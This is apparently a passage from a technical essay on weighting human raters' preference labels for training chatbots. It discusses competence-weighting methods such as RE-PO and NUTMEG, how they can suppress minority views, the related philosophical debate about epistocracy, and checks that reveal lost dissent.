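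On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores came mostly from raters who had labelled very few comparisons, so they reflect a lack of data more than bad work. Each score is the average of a rater's accuracy on the three true labels, one of which is a tie. A rater who never declares a tie gets zero on that label and can't score above 0.67 overall, even if they are right about every other comparison. The average score was 0.65, so reluctance to declare ties could explain much of the apparent unreliability.

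### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also estimate each rater's reliability, but they compare raters with the chatbot being trained instead of with one another. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice being the truly better one, and $\eta$ the rater's estimated reliability. The estimated probability that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

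RE-PO counts the label with weight $w$ and the opposite label with weight $1-w$. It then moves its estimate of the rater's reliability toward the average $w$ of their recent labels. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses a response that, according to the model, has only a 5% chance of being better. Then $w$ is 0.32, so training pushes the model mostly toward the response the rater rejected, whereas ordinary down-weighting would only reduce the label's influence.

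With labels from MultiPref, RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with a language model as judge, from 39.3% to 44.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B. The biggest gains on the benchmark's length-adjusted score, up to 7 percentage points, came from datasets with no rater identities, where Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of a single rater. Those gains are evidence that it can help to give less weight to labels the model assigns a low probability, but not that it helps to tell raters apart. The 7-point gain also depended on the starting value of $\eta$, and was between 2.4 and 2.9 points with three other starting values.

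Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers raters' true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They also tested this by adding random errors to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and RE-PO's estimates were close to the real error rates. Random errors are an easier case than raters who consistently want something different from what the model predicts. Such raters would also get a low $\eta$, but the test included none. The researchers acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

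Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, so neither measures how well a chatbot serves the preferences of individual raters, including those whose votes RGPO dropped or RE-PO reversed. To measure this, researchers could set aside some of each rater's comparisons before training and check how often the trained model prefers the response the rater chose. They would need to report results separately for raters with low reliability scores, because a model could do better on average while doing worse for them.

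## Whether competence weighting removes minority views

A rater can get a low reliability score by being careless or by wanting something different from most raters. Competence weighting could remove a minority view in three ways. The developer might measure agreement and treat it as accuracy. The people who write the gold items might share the majority's opinions. Or the raters who hold the minority view might be less accurate on questions with correct answers, and so lose influence on matters of preference too.

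All three can produce identical weights, so a developer has to look beyond the weights to find out which is happening.

### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

In the ten-rater pool, eight A raters and two B raters share an answer on 80 comparisons and hold opposite answers on 20. Everyone gives their own group's answer 90% of the time. Suppose the developer takes A's answers as the consensus, which is roughly what a majority vote would produce. An A rater matches the consensus 90% of the time. A B rater is just as careful but matches it only

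$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

or 74% of the time. If the developer treats these figures as competence, the log-odds rule gives each A rater a weight of 2.20 and each B rater 1.05. Group B's share of the total weight falls from 20% to

$$\frac{2 \times 1.046}{2 \times 1.046 + 8 \times 2.197} \approx 10.6\%$$

On the tied comparison, X now has 5 × 2.197 = 10.99 and Y has 3 × 2.197 + 2 × 1.046 = 8.68, so X wins. Under the log-odds rule, that margin corresponds to a probability of about 91% that X is correct, so the developer gets a confident label even though five equally careful people chose each response.

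The penalty grows with the amount of disagreement. If the groups hold opposite answers on a share $d$ of the comparisons, a B rater matches the consensus with probability $0.9 - 0.8d$. When $d$ is one half, B raters match the consensus no more often than random guessing would, so their weight is zero. When $d$ is larger, their weight is negative, and a sincere B vote for Y counts as evidence for X.

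The type of label determines how much of this reaches the training data. With hard labels, majority voting removes B's view from nearly all of the 20 split comparisons even when raters have equal weights, so competence weighting can remove little more. With soft labels, B's answer has a 42% share in the population, but the make-up of the rater pool reduces this to 26% of the equally weighted vote on those comparisons, and competence weighting reduces it further to 18.5%.

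### How repeated estimation deepens the effect

Dawid and Skene's algorithm can produce the same result even if nobody declares A's answers correct. It scores raters against estimates made from their own votes, so a large group has more influence on the estimates used to score everyone.

In a simplified version with one competence figure per rater, the first estimates for the ten-rater pool are the vote shares. Measured against these, A raters are right 81% of the time and B raters 74%, which gives weights of 1.47 and 1.02 and cuts B's share of the weight to 14.9%. The weighted votes then make almost every label near certain, and nearly all the labels on the split comparisons favour A. Against these sharper labels, A raters improve to 90%, while B raters stay at 74% because their losses on the 20 split comparisons offset their gains on the 80 shared ones. B's share of the weight falls to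 10.6%.

It stops there because the groups agree on most comparisons. Had they been opposed on more than half, B's weights would have turned negative.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a method called GLAD that allows for difficult items, so that dissent on a hard item costs a rater less. GLAD sets the probability that a rater labels an item correctly to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

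where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. This should help when people disagree because a question is confusing. But for any two raters with positive ability, the formula puts both above 50% on a given item or both below it. It can't describe two able groups that reliably give opposite answers, so it would still have to score the B raters as less able.

### Filters tested on real raters

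Fleisig and colleagues tested whether such methods remove careless raters or dissenters. They used two datasets in which spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly, had already been labelled. In DICES-350, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and 19 were labelled as spammers. In the other dataset, a survey, 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and 40 were labelled as spammers. The researchers scored everyone using MACE, CrowdTruth's worker quality score and average kappa, then removed the lowest scorers at a range of cut-offs. They used random scores as a control.

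They measured how accurately each method sorted raters into spammers and non-spammers, compared with a baseline of removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy, and removing anyone else lowers it by the same amount, so a method beats the baseline only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. In the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cut-off. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best when they removed 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline.

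This standard is demanding, but it is reasonable for a developer who wants to preserve opinions, because mistakenly removing a rater deletes all of that rater's judgements. Only 15% to 19% of the raters were spammers, so a filter could find spammers at twice the rate of random selection and still fail.

All three filters also generally reduced the variety of labels on each item, CrowdTruth fastest, but removing raters at random did not. As the filters removed more people, the average labels eventually moved away from those of the genuine raters. In the survey, this error changed little until a method had removed about 5% of the raters, and then grew.

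Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters. This limits the damage from filtering but leaves most spammers in place. On DICES-350 it means removing at most six people, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 spammers. In the survey it would leave 30 of the 40.

Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can raise their agreement scores. Suppose 70% of raters would call each of a set of items safe. Two careful raters then agree 58% of the time, while someone who clicks "safe" on everything agrees with a careful rater 70% of the time. In a test with artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to catch them in either dataset. MACE, which models raters' habits, caught them on DICES-350 but not in the survey. All three methods did well at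 catching artificial spammers who clicked at random.

In preference data, showing the two responses in random order solves part of this problem. Always clicking the first one is then equivalent to flipping a coin, and an agreement score will detect it. A rater who always chose the longer response without reading it would be harder to catch if most people also tended to favour longer responses. No similar fix prevents the loss of dissenters.

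The test also removed people, which is harsher than giving them less weight. Removing the two lowest scorers from the ten-rater pool would nearly always remove both B raters, whereas the log-odds rule leaves them 10.6% of the weight. The spam labels in both datasets came from other people's quality checks, which may have mislabelled some raters.

### Who disagrees with the majority

Earlier evidence suggests that low agreement is common and only weakly related to demographics. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual raters' labels with the majority's on eight tasks involving hate speech, sentiment and emotion. About a third of the 1,481 raters in the sentiment task had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label, as did 27 of the 82 raters who judged whether posts expressed disgust. The disgust figure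 may overstate disagreement, because raters had 28 emotions to consider and kappa can be low for a rare label even when people mostly agree.

Only the sentiment data included demographic details. Average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial difference is only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group, so race is a weak predictor of how often a particular person agrees with the majority. The significance test implies about 2,390 raters, but the dataset has 1,481, which makes the result harder to rely on.

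If a developer used these kappas as weights, the average Black rater would have 88% of the average White rater's weight. With the same reduction in average weight, a group making up 20% of the pool would have about 18% of the influence, a much smaller loss than in the ten-rater example. Raters who rarely match the majority would lose far more, whichever group they belong to.

Whether losing their votes matters depends on why they disagreed. Pandya and colleagues had an expert review 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets about sexism. In one dataset, raters decided whether posts were sexist, and the expert called 69% of the disagreements valid. Typical disputes concerned flattering generalisations about women and casual slurs. In the other, raters also chose among 11 types of sexism, and the expert called 76% valid. Many of those disputes arose because several labels fitted the same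 post and raters could pick only one. Letting them choose more than one would resolve much of this disagreement, which isn't a clash of values.

Majority voting also discarded some readings more than others. Five of the subtler types, including condescension and backhanded compliments, made up 11% of the labels under majority voting, compared with 26% when the researchers took the least popular choice on each post.

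The remaining disagreements, 31% in one sample and 24% in the other, were noise. That is a large share even though "valid" was a generous category, requiring only that someone could explain and justify the label. A RoBERTa classifier trained to detect sexist posts had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 with majority labels and 68 with the least popular ones. Noisier minority labels would produce such a gap, but it could also arise because different people dissented on different posts.

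Noise can also hurt a minority, because a small group has few other raters to dilute one person's mistakes. Suppose one of the two B raters in the ten-rater pool starts clicking at random. Group B's measured support for its own answer on the split comparisons falls from 90% to 70%, and post-stratification doubles the careless rater's weight. Giving careless raters less weight could therefore protect a minority view, but only if the score measures carelessness and a few raters produce most of the noise. If everyone slips occasionally, changing raters' weights can't separate the mistaken judgements from the rest.

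### Gold answers that match the majority's view

Gold items don't necessarily avoid the circularity of agreement scores, because they depend on an answer key. If the staff who write the key share group A's views and draw gold items from across the hundred comparisons, B raters will score 74% and get a weight of 1.05, as before. Adding more gold items would make this estimate more precise but no fairer. If the staff draw only from the 80 comparisons on which the groups agree, everyone scores 90% and the tie between X and Y remains.

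An expert's answer key can also favour the majority. In the larger of Pandya and colleagues' datasets, the majority's verdict on whether a post was sexist matched the expert's 97% of the time, and the least popular verdict matched it 85% of the time. On the type of sexism, the figures were 84% and 31%. Raters who sided with the majority would therefore have done better on gold items written by that expert. The majority may have been right more often, but we can't tell from these figures because the expert's judgement is the only standard available.

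Raters also adapt their answers to tests. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers label data, describes workers who suppress their own judgement and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear losing pay. A B rater who works out that the key favours gentle replies can raise their score by choosing them. Their choices then no longer record their own view, so no later reweighting can recover it.

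Before using a gold item on a subjective question, a developer can compare how often each group passes it. A large gap suggests that the item tests opinion. The same rule would be a mistake for questions about drug doses, where a gap may mean that one group knows less and the item is correctly measuring competence.

### When competence weighting helps a minority

Suppose the weights of 2.20 and 1.05 reflect real accuracy, perhaps because more A raters have medical training and the gold items concern drug doses. If the tied comparison is also about a dose, X should win. Group B loses influence because its votes carry less information about the answer. Using the same weights for a comparison about tone would be a mistake.

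Competence weighting can also let a small group win. For example, ten raters might be choosing between two doses. Three are pharmacists who are right 95% of the time, and seven are laypeople who are right 60% of the time. If all the pharmacists choose one dose and all the laypeople choose the other, the laypeople's dose wins under simple majority voting. Under the log-odds rule, the pharmacists' dose wins with a total weight of 8.83 to 2.84.

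To weight raters by competence, the developer first has to identify the competent ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation with five experts and seven mediocre raters. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's algorithm recovered 88.7%. A simpler reliability-weighted vote did no better than majority voting. With three votes, weighting changes the outcome only when one rater's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two.

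In the simulation's main version, two of the twelve raters were adversarial, meaning they were usually wrong. With five labels per item, Dawid and Skene's algorithm beat majority voting by 94.4% to 87.3%. Much of this larger gain probably comes from learning to reverse the adversarial raters' votes, which helps when the true labels are facts. But two sincere raters whose taste was the opposite of everyone else's would leave the same pattern in the data.

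Specialist knowledge does not require formal qualifications. Munir and colleagues cite research in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers. They argue that developers tend to recognise professional certificates and overlook this kind of expertise. If raters were judging whether travel advice would work for someone in a wheelchair, a test with checkable answers might well give wheelchair users' ratings more weight.

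### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find a correct minority answer without scoring anyone's past work. The researchers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which situation they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

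Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the Philadelphia problem, because people on both sides were about equally sure. But the people who said no knew something extra, which showed in their predictions of how others would answer. They expected to be outnumbered, while those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even votes, which left the rule less room to overturn the majority. On the art questions, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes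 needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%, so a minority could prevail.

Ordinary comparison tasks don't ask raters to predict other people's choices, so a developer would have to add that question. Raters could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they favour, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

More importantly, the rule works only for questions that have a correct answer. Suppose 30% of people prefer blunt replies but everyone expects the figure to be 15%. The rule would select the blunt reply, but a preference isn't right just because it is more common than people expected, and the other 70% prefer the gentle reply.

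### The demographic objection

Even when knowledge improves people's judgement, those who have it may judge worse for other reasons. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund raises this objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He accepts that education helps people to rule wisely, but argues that if educated people were also more racist than everyone else, their racism might cancel out the benefit.

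One repair is to give extra votes only to a subset of educated people that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the subset could still contain too many people with attitudes that nobody can measure reliably, or with some harmful trait that nobody has thought of. He requires a justification that every qualified point of view can accept, so a critic needs only a reasonable suspicion of this, not proof, to defeat the case for extra votes.

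The equivalent fix in the ten-rater pool is to rescale the competence weights so that group B has 40% of the total. Because everyone within a group has the same weight, this gives the post-stratification result, with X at 37.5%. In a real group, competence scores would vary. If they were based on agreement with the whole pool, then among B raters, those whose views were closest to A's would get the most weight. Group B would have its full share of the weight, but its most typical members would have little of it. Methods such as NUTMEG measure competence within groups to avoid this.

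Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, treat Estlund's point as a case of selection bias. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because they were at high risk to begin with. Similarly, knowledge might make each voter more likely to choose correctly even though knowledgeable voters as a group choose worse than other voters. For example, people may learn a lot about politics because they are partisan, and partisanship may distort how they use what they learn. Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no good reason to expect better decisions from voters who pass a test, but they don't conclude that universal suffrage is better.

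This objection depends on there being no direct measure of who votes correctly. For drug doses, a developer can measure this by giving the high scorers new gold items and checking whether they still do better. If they do, they are better at such questions even with any harmful traits that affect their answers. The objection therefore has little force for questions with checkable answers, but much more for questions of tone or politics, where a developer would have to assume that people who know about drug doses also have better values.

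In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan replies to Estlund by separating the complaint that unequal representation is unfair in itself from the complaint that it will harm people who are already disadvantaged. Brennan rejects the first because concern for fair procedures doesn't imply equal voting rights for everyone, and argues that the second relies on questionable empirical assumptions. A shorter version, *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), adds that real democracies have the same problem, since richer and otherwise advantaged people vote at higher rates. Equally weighted pools of volunteer raters have this problem too.

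Brennan's preferred answer is enlightened-preference voting. Everyone votes, and the government estimates what the public would choose if it were fully informed, while correcting for demographics. Suppose group A is 60% of a population and group B is 40%. Half of A and a quarter of B pass a knowledge test. Among those who pass, 65% of A and 20% of B prefer X. Counting only the people who pass gives X

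$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.20}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 54\%$$

The enlightened-preference estimate uses the informed members of each group to represent the whole group. This puts support for X at 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 47%, so X no longer wins. A developer who has raters' test scores and group membership could make the same estimate. It still assumes that the rest of group B would think like its informed members if they learned more, and the selection bias that Ingham and Wiens describe is a reason to doubt that.

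This reply does little to defend ordinary competence weighting. Brennan ranks eight voting systems by how well they avoid the demographic objection. Enlightened-preference voting comes first, ahead of both versions of universal suffrage, while giving knowledgeable people extra votes comes seventh. The log-odds rule is much closer to giving extra votes than to enlightened-preference voting.

*Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the same reasoning also counts against expecting better decisions from shifting power to less knowledgeable voters, and Estlund accepts that the objection is not a defence of equal votes. A developer who prefers equal weights has to justify them on other grounds, such as equal standing.

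### Why the loss goes unnoticed

The usual measures of data quality improve when dissenters lose influence. In the ten-rater pool, two randomly chosen raters agree 77% of the time on average. After the developer drops both B raters, the figure rises to 82%, so anyone who checks only agreement will think the filter worked. Munir and colleagues similarly object that developers can improve their scores on standard reliability metrics by removing divergent raters or labels.

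Testing the trained model may not reveal the problem. If the same weighted vote produces both the training and test labels, B's view will be missing from both sets, and a model that always gives A's answer will score almost perfectly.

Developers rarely keep the answers of the raters they remove, so people outside the project often can't check whether minority views were removed too. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and contacted researchers who had reported removing spammers. They found only two datasets that included both individual answers and identified spammers. In several other cases, the spammers' responses no longer existed.

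### Checks that reveal it

The most direct check is to compare each group's total weight before and after competence weighting. In the ten-rater pool, group B's share falls from 20% to 10.6%. A developer can use such a fall to identify which group's weights to examine, but it doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, since the group may really be less accurate on factual questions.

Another check is to list the hard labels that change and see whose answers they move toward. Any reweighting can reverse a close vote, so the developer should also shuffle the weights among the raters at random and count how many labels change, for comparison. A minority group may still have lost influence even if few labels change, because a group that was already losing most votes has few labels left to lose. An expert could read a sample of the changed labels, as in Pandya and colleagues' study, to see whether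 the weighting mostly removed noise.

Finally, the developer can measure error against each group's own labels. On the 20 split comparisons, 10% of A's votes and 90% of B's are for B's answer. The table shows how far the soft labels are from each group's percentage under three sets of weights.

| | Equal weights | Competence weights | Population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of the weight | 20% | 10.6% | 40% |
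| Soft label for X on the tied comparison | 50% | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Soft label for B's answer on the split comparisons | 26% | 18.5% | 42% |
| Error against A's own votes, in points | 16 | 8.5 | 32 |
| Error against B's own votes, in points | 64 | 71.5 | 48 |
| Average error over the ten raters, in points | 25.6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| Effective sample size | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |

Competence weighting has the lowest average error because eight of the ten raters are in group A and the labels have moved toward them. Its effective sample size is also almost unchanged, since halving the influence of two people out of ten hardly affects precision. A developer who looked only at these two figures would choose competence weights over population weights, even though competence weights give group B its largest error.

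To compare errors this way, the developer has to keep some votes from every rater out of training, including raters who later get little or no weight.

Once a check reveals a loss, the developer needs to know why the raters scored badly. Repeated items help distinguish careless raters, who contradict themselves, from sincere dissenters, who mostly don't. Agreement within the group also helps. The two B raters agree 82% of the time, as often as two A raters do, whereas random clicking would produce agreement only half the time.

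*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed method for safety ratings. It separates disagreement caused by mistakes from disagreement caused by vague instructions or by different values, since each needs a different response. The method records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model of which concepts lead a particular rater to call a text unsafe. If several low scorers consistently react to the same concept, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But a rater can be predictable and still careless, for example by giving every text the same answer.

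All checks by group are unreliable when a group is very small. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 raters, which excluded the two Middle Eastern raters, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters and the one non-binary rater. Where a dataset records no demographics, a developer can cluster raters by their answers and track each cluster's weight. This would also detect minority views held by people who share no demographic trait.

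## Measuring competence within groups

In the ten-rater pool, the B raters scored 74% only because the developer compared them with answers that came mostly from group A. Against group B's own answers, they score 90%, like everyone else. A developer can therefore measure each rater's competence within their own group, then use population shares to decide how much each group counts.

### Dividing a group's influence among its members

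Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ gives their own group's answer, and let $c_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. If group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the population, each of its raters gets the weight

$$w_i = P_g\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_{j \in g} c_j}$$

All ten raters have a $c_i$ of 2.20, so their competence weights are equal again. Each A rater gets 0.6/8 = 7.5% of the total and each B rater gets 0.4/2 = 20%, which gives group B its 40%. Y wins the tied comparison with 62.5% of the weighted vote. Post-stratification alone gave the same result, because competence weighting changes nothing when all raters are equally careful.

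Suppose instead that one B rater gives B's answer only 60% of the time. That rater's $c_i$ falls to 0.41, and group B's 40% splits into 33.8% for the careful rater and 6.2% for the careless one. The careless rater's errors now have little effect on the result, but the careful rater has a third of the total influence, and the effective sample size drops from 8 to about 6.

### How NUTMEG works

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, turned this idea into a statistical model. It extends MACE, which assumes one correct label per item, by allowing a different correct label for each group. The model assumes that labels arise as follows:

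1. Each item has one correct label for each group. Before anyone answers, all labels are equally likely.
2. Rater $j$ pays attention to an item with probability $\theta_j$, their competence.
3. An attentive rater gives their own group's correct label.
4. An inattentive rater picks a label according to a personal habit, $\xi_j$, such as choosing at random or always choosing the first response.

The algorithm uses the raters' labels to estimate each group's correct labels and each rater's competence and habits. It starts by assuming that most raters are either very reliable or very unreliable, but the developer can change this assumption.

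These steps don't link one group's correct labels to another's, so fitting the model is equivalent to running MACE separately within each group. A rater's score therefore depends only on people in the same group.

When nobody from a group has judged an item, NUTMEG estimates that group's label using the other groups' answers. It finds other items on which those groups gave the same answers, and averages the missing group's estimated labels on them. Suppose group A prefers X on a comparison that no group B rater has seen. If B agreed with A on 80% of the comparisons B did judge, NUTMEG puts the chance that B also prefers X at about 80%. It would assume the same chance of agreement on every comparison B hasn't judged, including those on which B actually disagrees with A. Ivey and colleagues let developers skip this step, and skipped it themselves when training models on real data.

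### Tests on simulated raters

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and collected five labels on each of 500 items. They varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite views from none to all, and the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels throughout. Majority voting, MACE, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and two related methods produce only one label per item, so they inevitably got steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels as disagreement rose.

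NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. These averages include simulations in which the groups disagreed about nearly everything, and MACE is bound to do badly in those. If the groups mostly agree, MACE may well do better, because it can compare a rater with everyone who labelled the same item.

NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when real disagreement was rare. Many items had only one minority label, which makes it hard to distinguish one person's mistake from the view of a whole group. This is a concern for real data, where demographic differences are often small.

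The simulation also favoured NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared the same true opinion. The simulated careless raters all chose at random. None kept repeating one answer like the spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data, although NUTMEG's habit parameter can represent such raters.

In another experiment, Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority group. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, and raters answered carelessly 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, NUTMEG needed five labels per item, counting labels from everyone, to recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy. When the minority made up 10%, it needed more than 15. Always using the majority's true label would give 80% accuracy.

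The number of labels from the group itself matters most. An item gets an average of 1.5 minority labels whether it has five labels from a pool with 30% minority raters or 15 from a pool with 10%. With five labels per item and a 10% minority, about 59% of items get no minority label. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, which is more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone. A developer could assign extra items to minority raters and correct the groups' shares afterwards with population weights.

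### Results on real ratings

The real data came from POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records raters' demographics. Ivey and colleagues ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, then trained a text classifier with a separate output for each group. They tested how closely its predictions matched the spread of each group's labels, using raters who had not contributed to the training data.

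For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or every rater's individual labels. For offensiveness, there were no significant differences. After looking through the offensiveness data, the researchers concluded that most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than groups. For instance, some people might find an encouraging remark offensive because it contains a swear word, whatever group they belong to.

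The politeness result doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring competence. The classifiers trained on majority votes and MACE's labels had a single output for everyone, while the NUTMEG classifier had one per group. A majority vote within each group would have been a useful control, because it keeps the groups separate without scoring anyone's competence. The experiment also left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so it provides little evidence about the smallest groups.

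### A group with two raters

The earlier calculation assumed that the developer knew which B rater was careless. With only two raters in the group, their votes can't reveal this. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, explain why, using a model in which a rater with reliability $\theta$ is right with probability $(1+\theta)/2$. This is the same as NUTMEG's competence if inattentive raters choose between two labels at random. Two raters then agree with probability

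$$\frac{1+\theta_1\theta_2}{2}$$

so their votes reveal only the product of their reliabilities. The careful B rater is right 90% of the time ($\theta = 0.8$) and the careless one 60% ($\theta = 0.2$), so they agree 58% of the time. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time would also agree 58% of the time. NUTMEG would still give the B raters competence scores, but these would depend largely on its starting assumptions.

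A third informative rater solves the problem in principle. Writing $C_{ij}$ for twice the agreement rate minus one, Bonald and Combes show that

$$\theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}$$

If the new B rater is also right 90% of the time, the two careful raters agree 82% of the time and each agrees with the careless one 58% of the time. The careless rater's $\theta^2$ is then 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.04, which gives the correct accuracy of 60%. As with Dawid and Skene's algorithm, we must still assume that raters are right more often than wrong on average.

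The raters must also have judged many of the same items. If each rater judges a random tenth of the items, any two raters share only 1%. The dataset then has to be about 100 times as large to measure reliability as precisely as if everyone had judged everything. In HH and PRISM, raters share no items.

The developer could use the 80 comparisons on which groups A and B agree, without recruiting anyone. On these, the careful B rater gives the shared answer 90% of the time and the careless one 60%. The developer doesn't know in advance which comparisons these are, but could start with those on which nearly everyone in both groups gave the same answer. NUTMEG can't use this evidence because it treats the groups' labels as unrelated.

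### Dissenters within a group

NUTMEG treats a rater who disagrees with their own group the way MACE treats a rater who disagrees with raters as a whole. Ivey and colleagues call any disagreement with the group "spam", whatever the reason, but acknowledge that views within real groups vary more than this allows.

In the tied comparison, five A raters chose X and three chose Y. If attentive A raters all share one answer and each gives it 90% of the time, there is a 99% chance that the answer is X and the three votes for Y were mistakes. By the same reasoning, group B's answer is almost certainly Y. Weighting these two group answers by population gives X about 60%, whereas weighting the individual votes gave X 37.5%. The winner changes even though both calculations use the same competence scores and population shares. A developer who wants to know what share of people prefer X should weight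 the votes, because the three A raters who preferred Y are part of that population.

Weighting the votes still penalises people who dissent repeatedly. Suppose the same three A raters also share B's answers on the 20 comparisons where the groups differ. They then match A's majority 74% of the time, as the B raters did under the original scoring. Their share of group A's influence falls from 37.5% to 22%, and Y's lead on the tied comparison shrinks from 62.5% to 53%. Group A still has 60% of the total weight and B has 40%, so checking the groups' totals would not reveal the problem.

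Since the 1980s, anthropologists have used a similar measure from cultural consensus theory, which estimates a group's shared answers and, at the same time, scores each member against them. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten language models prompted to respond like people from each country. On some topics, models scored higher on "cultural competence" than the average person from the relevant country. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that these higher scores reflect more typical answers, not better knowledge of the culture.

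The theory includes a way to check whether a group has a shared view. If one underlying pattern accounts for much more of the agreement between members than any other, it is reasonable to score people against that pattern. If two patterns are about equally strong, the group probably contains two camps, and a low score may only show which camp someone belongs to.

### Groups inferred from the answers

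NUTMEG requires the developer to choose the groups, and that choice determines which disagreements count as mistakes. Grouping raters by gender preserves differences between women and men but not those between older and younger women. Grouping them by every combination of traits would preserve more views but soon leave groups of one or two people.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) infers the groups from people's answers. In the version of cultural consensus theory it builds on, each person follows one of several sets of shared answers. A person's rating of an item is the shared answer plus a random error. The error's standard deviation is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence, so doubling competence halves the typical error. The model also allows for people who use mostly high scores or only the middle of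 the scale. This would be useful for PRISM's scores from 1 to 100, because people can score harshly without being careless.

Gürkan and Suchow's extension infers the number of groups from the data and uses a neural network's representation of each item to predict answers for new items. They tested it on ratings of risks, healthy foods, leaders, faces and humour, and found that it worked even when each person had rated few items.

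Inferring groups would let the three A dissenters join the B raters, which would restore the dissenters' competence scores. But censuses don't count inferred groups, so the developer would have to estimate each group's population share from a representative sample. Raters who all follow the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response without reading it, might also form a group and earn high competence scores within it.

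### Enlightened preferences

A careful rater who gives their group's answer may still be relying on a false belief. Enlightened-preference voting, the system Brennan favours, is meant to correct for this. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) explains a version of the statistical method behind it, which the political scientist Scott Althaus developed.

Researchers survey people about their political preferences and demographics and test their knowledge of politics. They then use a regression to estimate how the probability of holding a preference depends on knowledge and demographics. For each person, they set the knowledge score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged and predict the probability again. The average of these new probabilities is the public's estimated informed preference.

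For example, if full knowledge adds 0.41 to the log-odds of supporting a policy, a 40% chance of supporting it rises to 50%, but a 90% chance rises only to 93%. Across the survey questions Althaus analysed, the average change was 12.8 percentage points for individuals but 6.5 points for the public as a whole, because some individual changes cancelled each other out.

Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to a survey about the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Of the respondents who reported a vote, 49.4% had chosen Remain. The model estimated that 54.5% would have done so if fully informed.

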